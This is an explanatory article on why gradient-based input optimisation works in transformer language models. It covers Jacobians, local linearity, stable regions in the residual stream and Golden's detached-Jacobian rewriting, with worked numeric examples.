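# Local linearity of transformers and gradient-based input optimisation

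## What does it mean to optimise a transformer's input?

Input optimisation is a way of finding an input that makes a neural network produce a chosen result. In a language model, it changes the numbers that represent the text and keeps the model's weights fixed. The weights are the numbers that training changes, and they determine how the model turns any text into a prediction. Input optimisation uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small change would reduce an error fastest and makes that change.

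Interpretability researchers use such methods to test what a layer retains. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024), for instance, uses gradient descent from a random input to measure how much of a sentence can be rebuilt from one layer's activations. Other researchers look for inputs that produce a given behaviour. In soft prompting, the subject of *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), the behaviour is good performance on some task, and a short sequence of optimised vectors replaces a written instruction.

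The procedure often reaches its target. This needs explaining because a language model is a deep stack of nonlinear operations, while each step of gradient descent uses only the slope at a single point.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. The kind discussed here, the decoder-only transformer, takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next.

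A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's input embedding. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, has 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers each. Larger models have larger tables. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 8,192 numbers each (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). In GPT-2, "The sky is blue." is five tokens, so its embeddings contain 3,840 numbers in total, and input optimisation changes these numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each embedding to mark the token's position in the text.

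The vectors then pass through a series of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, and then scores every pair of positions:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score for position i and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values v. A mask gives later positions zero weight, so the output at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The weights also depend on the embeddings, which is one reason doubling an embedding does not simply double the output.

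The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It computes f(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers also use layer normalisation and skip connections around both attention and the feed-forward layer. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift; many newer models use a simpler version that only rescales. Skip connections add each part's input to its output, so each part adjusts the vector it receives instead of replacing it.

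A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities (*The Life of a Token*, 2026).

### The optimisation loop

F denotes the part of the model that maps the input embeddings to the quantity the experimenter cares about. The loop runs as follows.

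1. Fix the weights, and choose starting embeddings e₀. These can belong to a real sentence or be random numbers.
2. Choose a target y*. It can be an output distribution, for example one that puts nearly all the probability on "green" after "The sky is". It can also be a hidden state that some other sentence produced.
3. Run the model on the current embeddings eₙ and compute a loss L, a single number that is zero when F(eₙ) equals the target and grows as the two move apart.
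4. Send the gradient back to the embeddings. The gradient ∇L holds one entry for every number in eₙ, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number alone increased.
5. Take a step of size η against the gradient: eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − η∇L.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the loss is small enough or the step budget runs out.

The step size η, also known as the learning rate, can make the difference between a run that converges and one that does not.

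Published versions differ in the details. The web essay *Sentence Representation with Language Models* starts from random embeddings, uses the sum of absolute differences between the current and target activations as its loss, and reduces η to a tenth of its starting value over the run. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recover a sentence one token at a time. They minimise the mean squared error between GPT-2's last-layer hidden state and the target using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each coordinate. Their standard set-up allows up to 1,000 steps per token. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses an output distribution as the target, and fits embeddings so that the model gives a set of documents the same probabilities as it does after the original prompt.

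Gradient-based methods work on embeddings rather than token numbers because token numbers are only labels. Token 4,001 need have nothing in common with token 4,002, and there is no token 4,001.3, so we can't measure how the loss changes when the number rises slightly. Looking up a row of the embedding matrix by its number is therefore not differentiable. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the usual workaround, which is to represent the token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the token's place and multiply that list by the embedding matrix. The product is the same row, and multiplication has a derivative. Some methods use that derivative to guess which real token to swap in next, so they only ever use tokens from the vocabulary.

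GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, so a gradient step on the input will almost always land between them, on a vector that matches no token. The model can still compute an output from that vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer's last hidden state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings when its nonlinear functions are smooth, as GPT-2's are, so it has derivatives of every order at every input. To get words back at the end, the experimenter has to replace each optimised vector with the embedding of a real token, a step called projection.

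### The Jacobian and the gradient

The slope of a function with many inputs and many outputs is a matrix. The Jacobian J of a model is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its input embeddings: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j alone changes. A function with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see how it works. Take

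F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂, x₁x₂)

at the input (2, 1), where the output is (5, 2). The Jacobian there is

```
J  =  | 2x₁   1  |  =  | 4   1 |
      | x₂    x₁ |     | 1   2 |
```

The 4 in the corner means that a tiny increase in x₁ raises the first output four times as much.

Suppose the target is (4, 3). The residual r, the current output minus the target, is (1, −1), and the loss ½‖r‖², half the sum of the squared residuals, is 1. To find the gradient, differentiate the loss with respect to input j. The target is constant, so the derivative of rᵢ is just the Jacobian entry Jᵢⱼ, and

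∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ Jᵢⱼ, which in matrix form is ∇L = Jᵀr.

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, Jᵀr = (4·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 2·(−1)) = (3, −1). A step with η = 0.1 moves the input from (2, 1) to (1.7, 1.1), which changes the output to (3.99, 1.87) and reduces the loss from 1 to about 0.64.

The formula is exact for any differentiable function at the point where we evaluate it, so the derivation doesn't require F to be even approximately linear. Linearity matters only once the input moves. A linear approximation of F with slope J predicts an output of (3.9, 1.9) after the step, which differs from the true output by 0.09 and 0.03. F is locally linear if such errors stay small within a stated distance of the starting input.

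Other losses change only the vector that Jᵀ multiplies. When the outputs are logits and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction, this vector is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities.

For a real model J is large. Ten tokens in GPT-2 small make 7,680 input numbers, the last layer holds as many again, and the Jacobian between them has about 59 million entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gets Jᵀr without ever forming this matrix. By the chain rule, as *The Mode of Null-A* (2026) sets out, the Jacobian of a whole program is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, J = J_T−1 ⋯ J₁J₀. Transposing reverses the order:

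Jᵀr = J₀ᵀ(J₁ᵀ(⋯(J_T−1ᵀ r)))

The computation starts with r at the output and multiplies it by the transpose of one step's Jacobian at a time, so it only carries a vector backwards. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) gives the compute for one such product as a constant multiple of the compute for running the function forwards. Computing the full Jacobian takes one product for each output, or 7,680 backward passes in the GPT-2 example, while a gradient step takes only one. An experimenter can therefore run input optimisation to the end and learn very little about J.

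### Three meanings of success

In the example, the target (4, 3) is the output of F at the input (1, 3). Further steps of the same size from (1.7, 1.1) slowly move the input to about (1.30, 2.30), where the output is also (4, 3). The loss goes to zero even though the optimisation doesn't recover the original input.

For a language model, successful input optimisation can mean that the loss fell to nearly zero, that the procedure recovered the original input, or that the result is readable text. The evidence for each is quite different.

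A falling loss is the most common of these outcomes, but it is not guaranteed. In the soft-prompt experiments of *Prompts have evil twins*, the optimised embeddings' effect on the model grew closer to that of the original prompt as the number of documents increased. In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, however, getting a trained GPT-2's output close to the target took on the order of a hundred times as many iterations as with an untrained one, and often could not be done in a feasible number.

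Recovery depends heavily on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token web extracts exactly. Their procedure checks thousands of real tokens near each optimised vector, and the higher figure comes from a wider search as well as more steps, so the checking accounts for some of the success. At some positions the loss converged and the procedure still chose the wrong token. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. This does not rule out what happened in the two-number example, because their theorem compares sequences of real tokens, while gradient descent moves through arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that, for arbitrary vectors, there is generally no guarantee that an input with a matching output resembles the original.

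Optimised inputs rarely translate into readable text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector of a soft prompt with its nearest token produces gibberish, and that feeding this gibberish back into the model loses the whole performance gain. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, note that the projected text can even contradict the task that the prompt performs well. However, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* found that the nearest tokens to a single optimised vector tend to be related words, although the sequence as a whole has little meaning. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into fluent English, and the translations kept about 32% of the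 original performance on average. Optimising purely for effect also produces gibberish when the search is restricted to real tokens, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had to add a term for fluency to their objective.

### The question of near-linearity

If a transformer were exactly linear in its input embeddings, the falling loss would be easy to explain. Every local minimum of the squared loss would be a global minimum, so gradient descent with a small enough fixed step would bring the loss down to the lowest value any input can reach. This motivates the proposal that transformers are close to linear around each input, and that this is why gradient descent succeeds.

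The phrase "locally linear" can refer to different claims. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses it to mean that a layer's response to a change in its activations is approximately linear, closely enough to plan interventions with. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for an exact rewriting of the model as a matrix, the detached Jacobian. This matrix reproduces the output at one input, but a small change to the input can change the matrix substantially. A model could therefore have such a matrix at every input and still be strongly nonlinear.

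Neither claim is the same as saying that gradient descent succeeds. Gradient descent lowers the loss on many curved functions, including the two-number example, if the steps are small enough. Even a ten-token prompt also gives it thousands of numbers to adjust, and with that many, inputs that produce the right output may be so common that one is always nearby. The loss could therefore fall because of near-linearity or for another reason.

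## Are there regions of input space where a transformer is linear?

Some neural networks are exactly linear within parts of their input space, apart from an added constant. A function of this kind, Ax + b, is called affine. Networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU are affine piece by piece, and a network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show why:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)
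y  = h₁ + 2h₂
```

A unit is on when the number inside its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. That leaves four cases, each with its own formula.

| Units that are on | Output y |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| h₁ only | x₁ − x₂ |
| h₂ only | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 |
| both | 3x₁ + x₂ − 4 |

The inputs that share a row of the table form an activation region. At (3, 1) both units are on, the output is 6 and the Jacobian is (3, 1). The tangent approximation at this point is exact wherever both units are on. At (2, 1), for example, the approximation and the network both give 3. At (1, 2) the unit h₁ is off, and the approximation gives 1 while the network gives 2. The nearest boundary of the region is about 1.41 away from (3, 1), so the approximation is exact up to that distance and can be wrong beyond it.

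Deeper ReLU networks are also affine once we fix which units are on, because each layer then multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, and a chain of affine functions is affine. *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes such networks as splines, functions assembled from simple pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that randomly initialised networks have far fewer, with the average number along a straight line growing only in proportion to the number of units. It also finds that the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, so in a large network exact linearity may extend only a tiny distance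 from a given input.

### Why transformers have no exactly linear regions

GPT-2's feed-forward layers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and many newer models use a similar function called SiLU. Neither has a corner at which a unit switches on. Softmax and layer normalisation are smooth as well. A transformer built from such parts is real-analytic in its input embeddings, meaning that around every input it equals its Taylor series. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this part by part. Exponentials, matrix products and the reciprocal square root in layer normalisation are all analytic (the last because implementations add a small positive constant under the root), and a composition of analytic functions is also analytic.

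An analytic function that is affine on any small ball of inputs is affine everywhere. Suppose an analytic model f equals Ax + b on such a ball. The difference g(x) = f(x) − Ax − b is also analytic, and it is zero on the whole ball. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. The ball has volume, so g is zero everywhere and f equals Ax + b for every input.

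GPT-2 can't be affine everywhere. Its final layer normalisation keeps its output within a fixed bound however large the embeddings become, and the only bounded affine functions are constants. If GPT-2 were affine everywhere, it would therefore give the same output for every input, which it doesn't.

Going back to ReLU would not restore the exact linear regions. The original 2017 transformer used ReLU in its feed-forward layers, but fixing which units are on still leaves the nonlinear softmax and normalisation. The resulting function is analytic and bounded, so the same argument applies, and the model can be affine on a ball only if its output is constant there.

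This rules out exact linearity, but a model can still come very close, so the size of the error is what matters in practice. For instance, GELU(5) is about 0.0000014 less than 5.

### How far the tangent approximation holds

For a model f with Jacobian J at the input x, the error of the tangent approximation after a change δ is

E(δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives the standard bound on this error for a single output, which in the paper is the log-odds of a behaviour as a function of a hidden representation. If the second derivative in any direction is at most M in absolute value throughout the neighbourhood, then |E(δ)| ≤ (M/2)‖δ‖². The paper assumes such an M exists but does not measure it.

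Halving δ cuts this bound to a quarter, while the predicted change Jδ only halves. The relative error therefore shrinks towards zero as δ shrinks, for any smooth function with a non-zero slope, however curved it is. For x² at x = 1, the error is 0.5% of the predicted change for a step of 0.01, and 100% for a step of 2. Whether x² is locally linear at 1 depends on the step size, and the same is true of a transformer. *LAMP* (2025), a method that fits linear surrogates to the outputs of language models, estimates the curvature from samples and discards perturbations beyond a calculated radius, which gets smaller as the curvature grows.

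There are few direct measurements in language models, and the most relevant ones concern hidden states. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences, and ran pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on the clean and damaged versions. They then moved the clean hidden state at the last token position a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way towards the damaged one. At each point they compared the true change in a logit with the change the gradient predicted.

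The prediction was close at a quarter of the distance but much worse at the full distance, especially for prompts where the damage made the model answer wrongly. The errors on those prompts were four to eight times as large as on prompts where the answer stayed correct, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

Garg and Beck attribute this gap to curvature. They argue, unconvincingly, that a difference in the size of the displacements can't explain it, because the ratio between the two groups grows with distance, from about two at a quarter of the way to about four at the end.

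A purely quadratic error would grow sixteenfold in both groups between those two points and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio grows, so higher-order terms matter, and larger displacements would make those terms grow faster too. Whether or not this explanation is right, the tangent works at a quarter of the distance and often fails at the full distance.

Training can change how far from an input the linear approximation holds. Garg and Beck fine-tuned a small attention-only model on number sequences with half the entries corrupted. The model then tolerated far more corruption, and the ratio of its tangent error to the size of the displacement fell.

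In a similar test on weights, *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) measured how far the linear approximation holds. It moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient for 100 factual statements and compared the predicted logit changes with the actual ones. The predictions were accurate for steps up to length 0.01 but broke down at 0.1. These figures don't carry over to input embeddings, which have a different scale and affect the output differently.

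*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a much smaller discrepancy, about one part in a million, for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. However, it obtains this figure by multiplying the detached Jacobian by the same input at which it was computed, so δ is zero and the test doesn't involve E(δ). The ordinary Jacobian fails the same test, but that isn't evidence of curvature. An affine function Ax + b would fail it too, because multiplying the Jacobian A by x leaves out b.

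### Small steps and token swaps

Input optimisation can take steps as small as the experimenter likes. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding from e to e′ in a single jump, and the vocabulary decides how long that jump is. The first-order estimate of its effect on the loss is

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ gᵀ(e′ − e),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) used this kind of estimate in *HotFlip* to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it in *AutoPrompt* to choose the tokens of a prompt.

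Scoring tokens by gradient is attractive because it is fast. One backward pass gives g, and multiplying the embedding matrix by g scores every token in GPT-2's vocabulary at once. Testing each token directly would take 50,257 forward passes.

The two-number example from the previous section shows how using the gradient to choose a replacement can increase the loss. At the input (2, 1), the loss is 1 and its gradient is (3, −1). Suppose the only "tokens" available as replacements are (1, 3) and (0, 3). The estimated changes in the loss are −5 and −8 respectively, so (0, 3) looks better. But the true loss is 0 at (1, 3) and 5 at (0, 3). Both estimates also imply a negative loss, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

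A linear estimate keeps falling the further a candidate lies in the downhill direction, so it tends to favour distant candidates, for which it is least reliable. AutoPrompt therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist, and runs the model on each shortlisted token before choosing. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, does the same with changes to hidden states, using a first-order approximation to select a few interventions and then the full model to determine whether they work. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues can also use gradients to decide which tokens to try first, but it accepts a token only if the resulting hidden state matches, so a poor estimate slows the search without making the answer wrong.

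### Stable regions

Experiments on hidden states show how much a tangent can miss over the length of a token swap. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded their hidden states A and B at the last token position after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with a mixture of the two states, and measured how far the last layer's output F moved:

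d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

They did this for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. If F were linear between A and B, d(α) would be a straight line.

For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line in Qwen2-0.5B. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". The curve is nearly flat at A, so the tangent there predicts almost no change, even though the output has changed completely by the time the state reaches B.

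Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps grew sharper during training, so training makes a model less linear along these paths.

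Stable regions also seem to be much larger than activation regions. A path between dissimilar prompts appeared to cross only one boundary between stable regions, whereas the researchers expected many individual units to switch along it. This evidence is indirect because they didn't count the switches. Qwen2 and OLMo also use smooth activation functions, so they have no exact activation regions to compare with.

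The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found flat areas in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated an early hidden state towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the output started to change substantially. This angle depended heavily on the direction, so a single radius describes a stable region poorly. Some directions affected the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as others. Rotating towards a direction that stood for a concept, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", changed the output substantially at a smaller angle than rotating towards a mixture of two such directions.

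The answer may differ for vectors that no text produces, which input optimisation mostly passes through. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed circular paths through the hidden states of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how fast the output changed along them. States from real text lay in areas where the output changed slowly, separated by barriers where it changed quickly. Artificial states with similar statistics also lay in slow-changing areas, but had no barriers between them. By contrast, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no slow-changing areas around artificial states. It built them differently, by combining features that a separate network had extracted from GPT-2, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, results for real prompts are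 an unreliable guide to the vectors between them.

Inside a stable region the tangent approximation is very accurate, because the model's output hardly changes and the Jacobian J correctly predicts that. But such a small Jacobian also makes the input very hard to optimise by gradient descent. The gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr, where r is the residual, so if J shrinks every input change a thousandfold, the gradient is at most a thousandth of the length of r. The gradient can therefore be almost zero even when the output is far from its target.

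This difficulty is probably smaller than the experiments suggest. Most of them change one hidden state along a path chosen in advance, whereas gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest and can change the embeddings at every position. A region that is flat along the line between two prompts may still have a useful slope in another direction.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "region" in an unrelated sense. It divides hidden states into clusters and describes the variation within each cluster using ten directions. These regions show where hidden states tend to lie, not whether the model responds linearly to a change.

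### Linearity from one layer to the next

A well-known paper makes a separate claim about linearity. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the hidden states of many tokens before and after each layer in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They put the states before the layer in a matrix X and those after it in a matrix Y, centred both and scaled them to the same overall size. They then looked for the single matrix A that best turns X into Y:

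linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means that one matrix accounts for the layer's effect on every token in the sample. The reported scores were around 0.99.

Much of this linearity comes from the skip connections. Suppose a layer's own contribution is a tenth as large as the input it is added to, and no linear map can predict any of it. Copying the input would still give a score of about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the contributions are small, and that the scores fell markedly when they subtracted the input from the output. An earlier study, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), fitted linear maps to BERT's feed-forward computation, and these maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

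The scores fell on average during pretraining, which fits the sharpening that Janiak and colleagues observed. During fine-tuning, scores computed without the skip connection's contribution rose in every model and task tested. The increase was 0.38 for OPT-1.3B on one question-answering task but only 0.004 for GPT-2 on another task.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt disputes a related idea, that the residual stream gives us a reason to expect linear behaviour. The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states at one token position. Each layer adds a vector to it, and some researchers expect linearity because the final state is the sum of these additions. Hewitt replies that the sum is linear only in the additions themselves. If we add a vector v to an early hidden state, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different addition, so the final state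 doesn't just shift by v or by some simple function of v. A network without skip connections is linear in the same trivial sense, because its output is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. He accepts that adding vectors to hidden states often works in practice, but argues that experiments have to establish this because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

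This objection is compatible with a score of 0.99, which was measured on typical hidden states, but it is a reason not to treat that score as a property of the whole model. Razzhigaev and colleagues themselves point out that a stack of nearly linear layers can produce a nonlinear result.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the Jacobian, a local linear approximation, to build one affine map for a whole relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. It then applies that map to the hidden states of different musicians. This works only if the model is close to linear across all of those states, which is a much stronger condition than local linearity around one of them.

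A good linear fit across many inputs doesn't guarantee a stable slope at any one of them. Between −1 and 1, a straight line explains more than 99.9% of the variance of the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), but the function's derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Gradient descent follows the derivative, so it would often move up the fitted line instead of down.

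## What does a transformer's Jacobian say about its behaviour near an input?

Every step of input optimisation uses the Jacobian at the current embeddings, and researchers have measured such matrices in several language models. The matrix in James Golden's May 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Are Locally Linear Mappings*, is not the Jacobian that gradient descent uses, so the paper does not directly answer the question of near-linearity, although its title suggests that it does.

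### Golden's detached Jacobian

Golden published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025, retitled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. It calls the models "pointwise" linear.

The exact rewriting works because most operations in recent transformers have the form A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a prompt x* and then holds each A(x) fixed at its value from that run, A(x*).

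| Operation | What the model computes | What Golden holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √var(x) | the divisor, √var(x*) |
| Swish activation | x · sigmoid(βx) | the gate, sigmoid(βx*) |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V | the attention weights |

Many newer models use SiLU, which is Swish with β = 1, and the method handles GELU in the same way. In attention, the values V stay variable because they are a linear function of x. The model's output doesn't change, because each constant equals the number the model computed.

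Every operation now multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and a chain of fixed matrices is itself a fixed matrix. The detached Jacobian is the set of these end-to-end matrices, one for each token i:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and y is the final hidden state from which the model computes its next-token logits. In Llama 3.2 3B each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each Jᵢ⁺ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The formula has no constant term because the linear layers of these models have no biases. GPT-2's linear layers have biases, so the equivalent formula for GPT-2 would need a constant term.

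Golden tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and confirmed the identity outside the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, for instance in Phi 4 and OLMo 2. The error of about one part in a million was for single precision. In the later version of the paper, Golden reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, as we would expect if the identity is exact and the only error comes from rounding.

The matrices are also close to rank one, meaning they send almost every input to a multiple of the same output vector. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main input directions. A rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1, and over 100 short phrases the matrix for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

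The main directions of these matrices often correspond to recognisable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". When Golden converted the main output directions into tokens, they included "most" and "first". The tokens whose embeddings were closest to the main input directions included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with others that had no clear connection to the prompt. He repeated the analysis on the intermediate layers of Qwen 3 14B. The early layers gave unintelligible tokens, but words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" were clear by layer 25.

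### Why an exact reconstruction is not local linearity

None of these findings requires the model to be nearly linear around the prompt. For any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix

M = f(x)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

satisfies Mx = f(x) exactly. It has rank one, its output direction is the output itself, and its input direction is the input itself, so decoding it would return the predicted token and the words of the prompt. This matrix exists however sharply f curves. Golden's matrices contain more information than M because they come from the model's own weights, but their exactness, low rank and sensible decodings are not evidence of local linearity.

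A single activation function shows the difference between a frozen map and a slope. Take f(x) = x·sigmoid(x) at x = 2. The gate, sigmoid(2), is 0.881, and the frozen map 0.881x gives the correct output of 1.762. The true slope also includes the change in the gate:

f′(x) = sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)(1 − sigmoid(x))

At x = 2 this is 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091. If the input then moves to 2.1, the three calculations give different results.

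| | Slope | Output at 2 | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | varies | 1.7616 | 1.8709 |
| Tangent approximation | 1.091 | 1.7616 | 1.8707 |
| Frozen map | 0.881 | 1.7616 | 1.8497 |

The frozen map underestimates the change in the output by about 19%, and the tangent by about 0.2%. Reducing the step to 0.01 cuts the tangent's error to about 0.02% but leaves the frozen map's error at about 19%.

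The frozen map can even get the direction of change wrong. At x = −2 the gate is 0.119, so the frozen map predicts that raising x will raise the output. But the true slope there is −0.091, and moving x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247. Gradient descent uses the true slope, so it would move the input in the right direction.

If a whole transformer is written as f(x) = A(x)x, a small change dx in the input changes the output by A(x)dx + (dA)x, where dA is the resulting change in A. The detached Jacobian keeps the first term and drops the second, which includes the effect of every shift in attention from one token to another.

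Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the input itself. He adds that this limitation matters less for language models, since they normally receive only the embeddings of real tokens and there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. Input optimisation is an exception because it does explore that space.

One of Golden's experiments applies the matrix to a different input from the one it was computed for. He computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations for that prompt. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures semantic content, which may be right, but it doesn't show that the matrix predicts the model's response to new inputs.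 A matrix close to rank one gives nearly the same output direction whatever we multiply it by, so the procedure may just add a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector.

### What the ordinary Jacobian's singular values mean

The ordinary Jacobian J describes how the output responds to a small change in the input. Its singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, breaks that response into independent parts. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. A tiny input change of length ε along vᵢ changes the output by σᵢε along uᵢ.

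At (2, 1), the Jacobian of the earlier two-number function has rows (4, 1) and (1, 2), and its singular values are about 4.41 and 1.59. A change of length 0.01 along the input direction for the larger singular value, (0.92, 0.38), moves the output by about 0.044. The same change along the direction for the smaller one, (−0.38, 0.92), moves it by about 0.016.

When a singular value is zero, a small change along its input direction has no first-order effect. Every prompt of more than one token has many such directions if the target is a single hidden state. In GPT-2 small, a ten-token prompt has 7,680 input numbers and the final hidden state at the last position has 768, so at least 6,912 independent directions leave that state unchanged to first order. Gradient descent is also slow to correct errors along output directions whose singular values are small but non-zero.

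The condition number σ₁/σₘᵢₙ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is often used to measure how unequal the singular values are. It is 2.8 in the example. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) gives the term a different meaning, the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input when both are measured in relative terms. For ordinary vector lengths this is σ₁‖x‖/‖F(x)‖, or about 1.8 in the example, so a 1% change in the input can change the output by up to about 1.8%. A model can be very sensitive in this sense even when all its singular values are equal, in which case gradient descent would have no slow directions.

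Two functions can have the same value and slope at a point but differ in how far the tangent approximation holds. For example, x² and 2x − 1 both have the value 1 and the slope 2 at x = 1, but only the second is linear. The Jacobian at one input is therefore not enough to tell whether a transformer is locally linear there. We have to compare Jacobians at nearby inputs, or change the input and measure the error of the linear approximation.

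### Singular values measured in language models

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed ordinary Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using last-token hidden states from 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In the first five layers of Llama, the largest singular value was typically around a million times the smallest. This ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, then rose to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve.

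They also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to estimate how a change at the first layer affects the final hidden state. To summarise the result they used the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ²

A Jacobian's effective rank is k if k of its singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers together.

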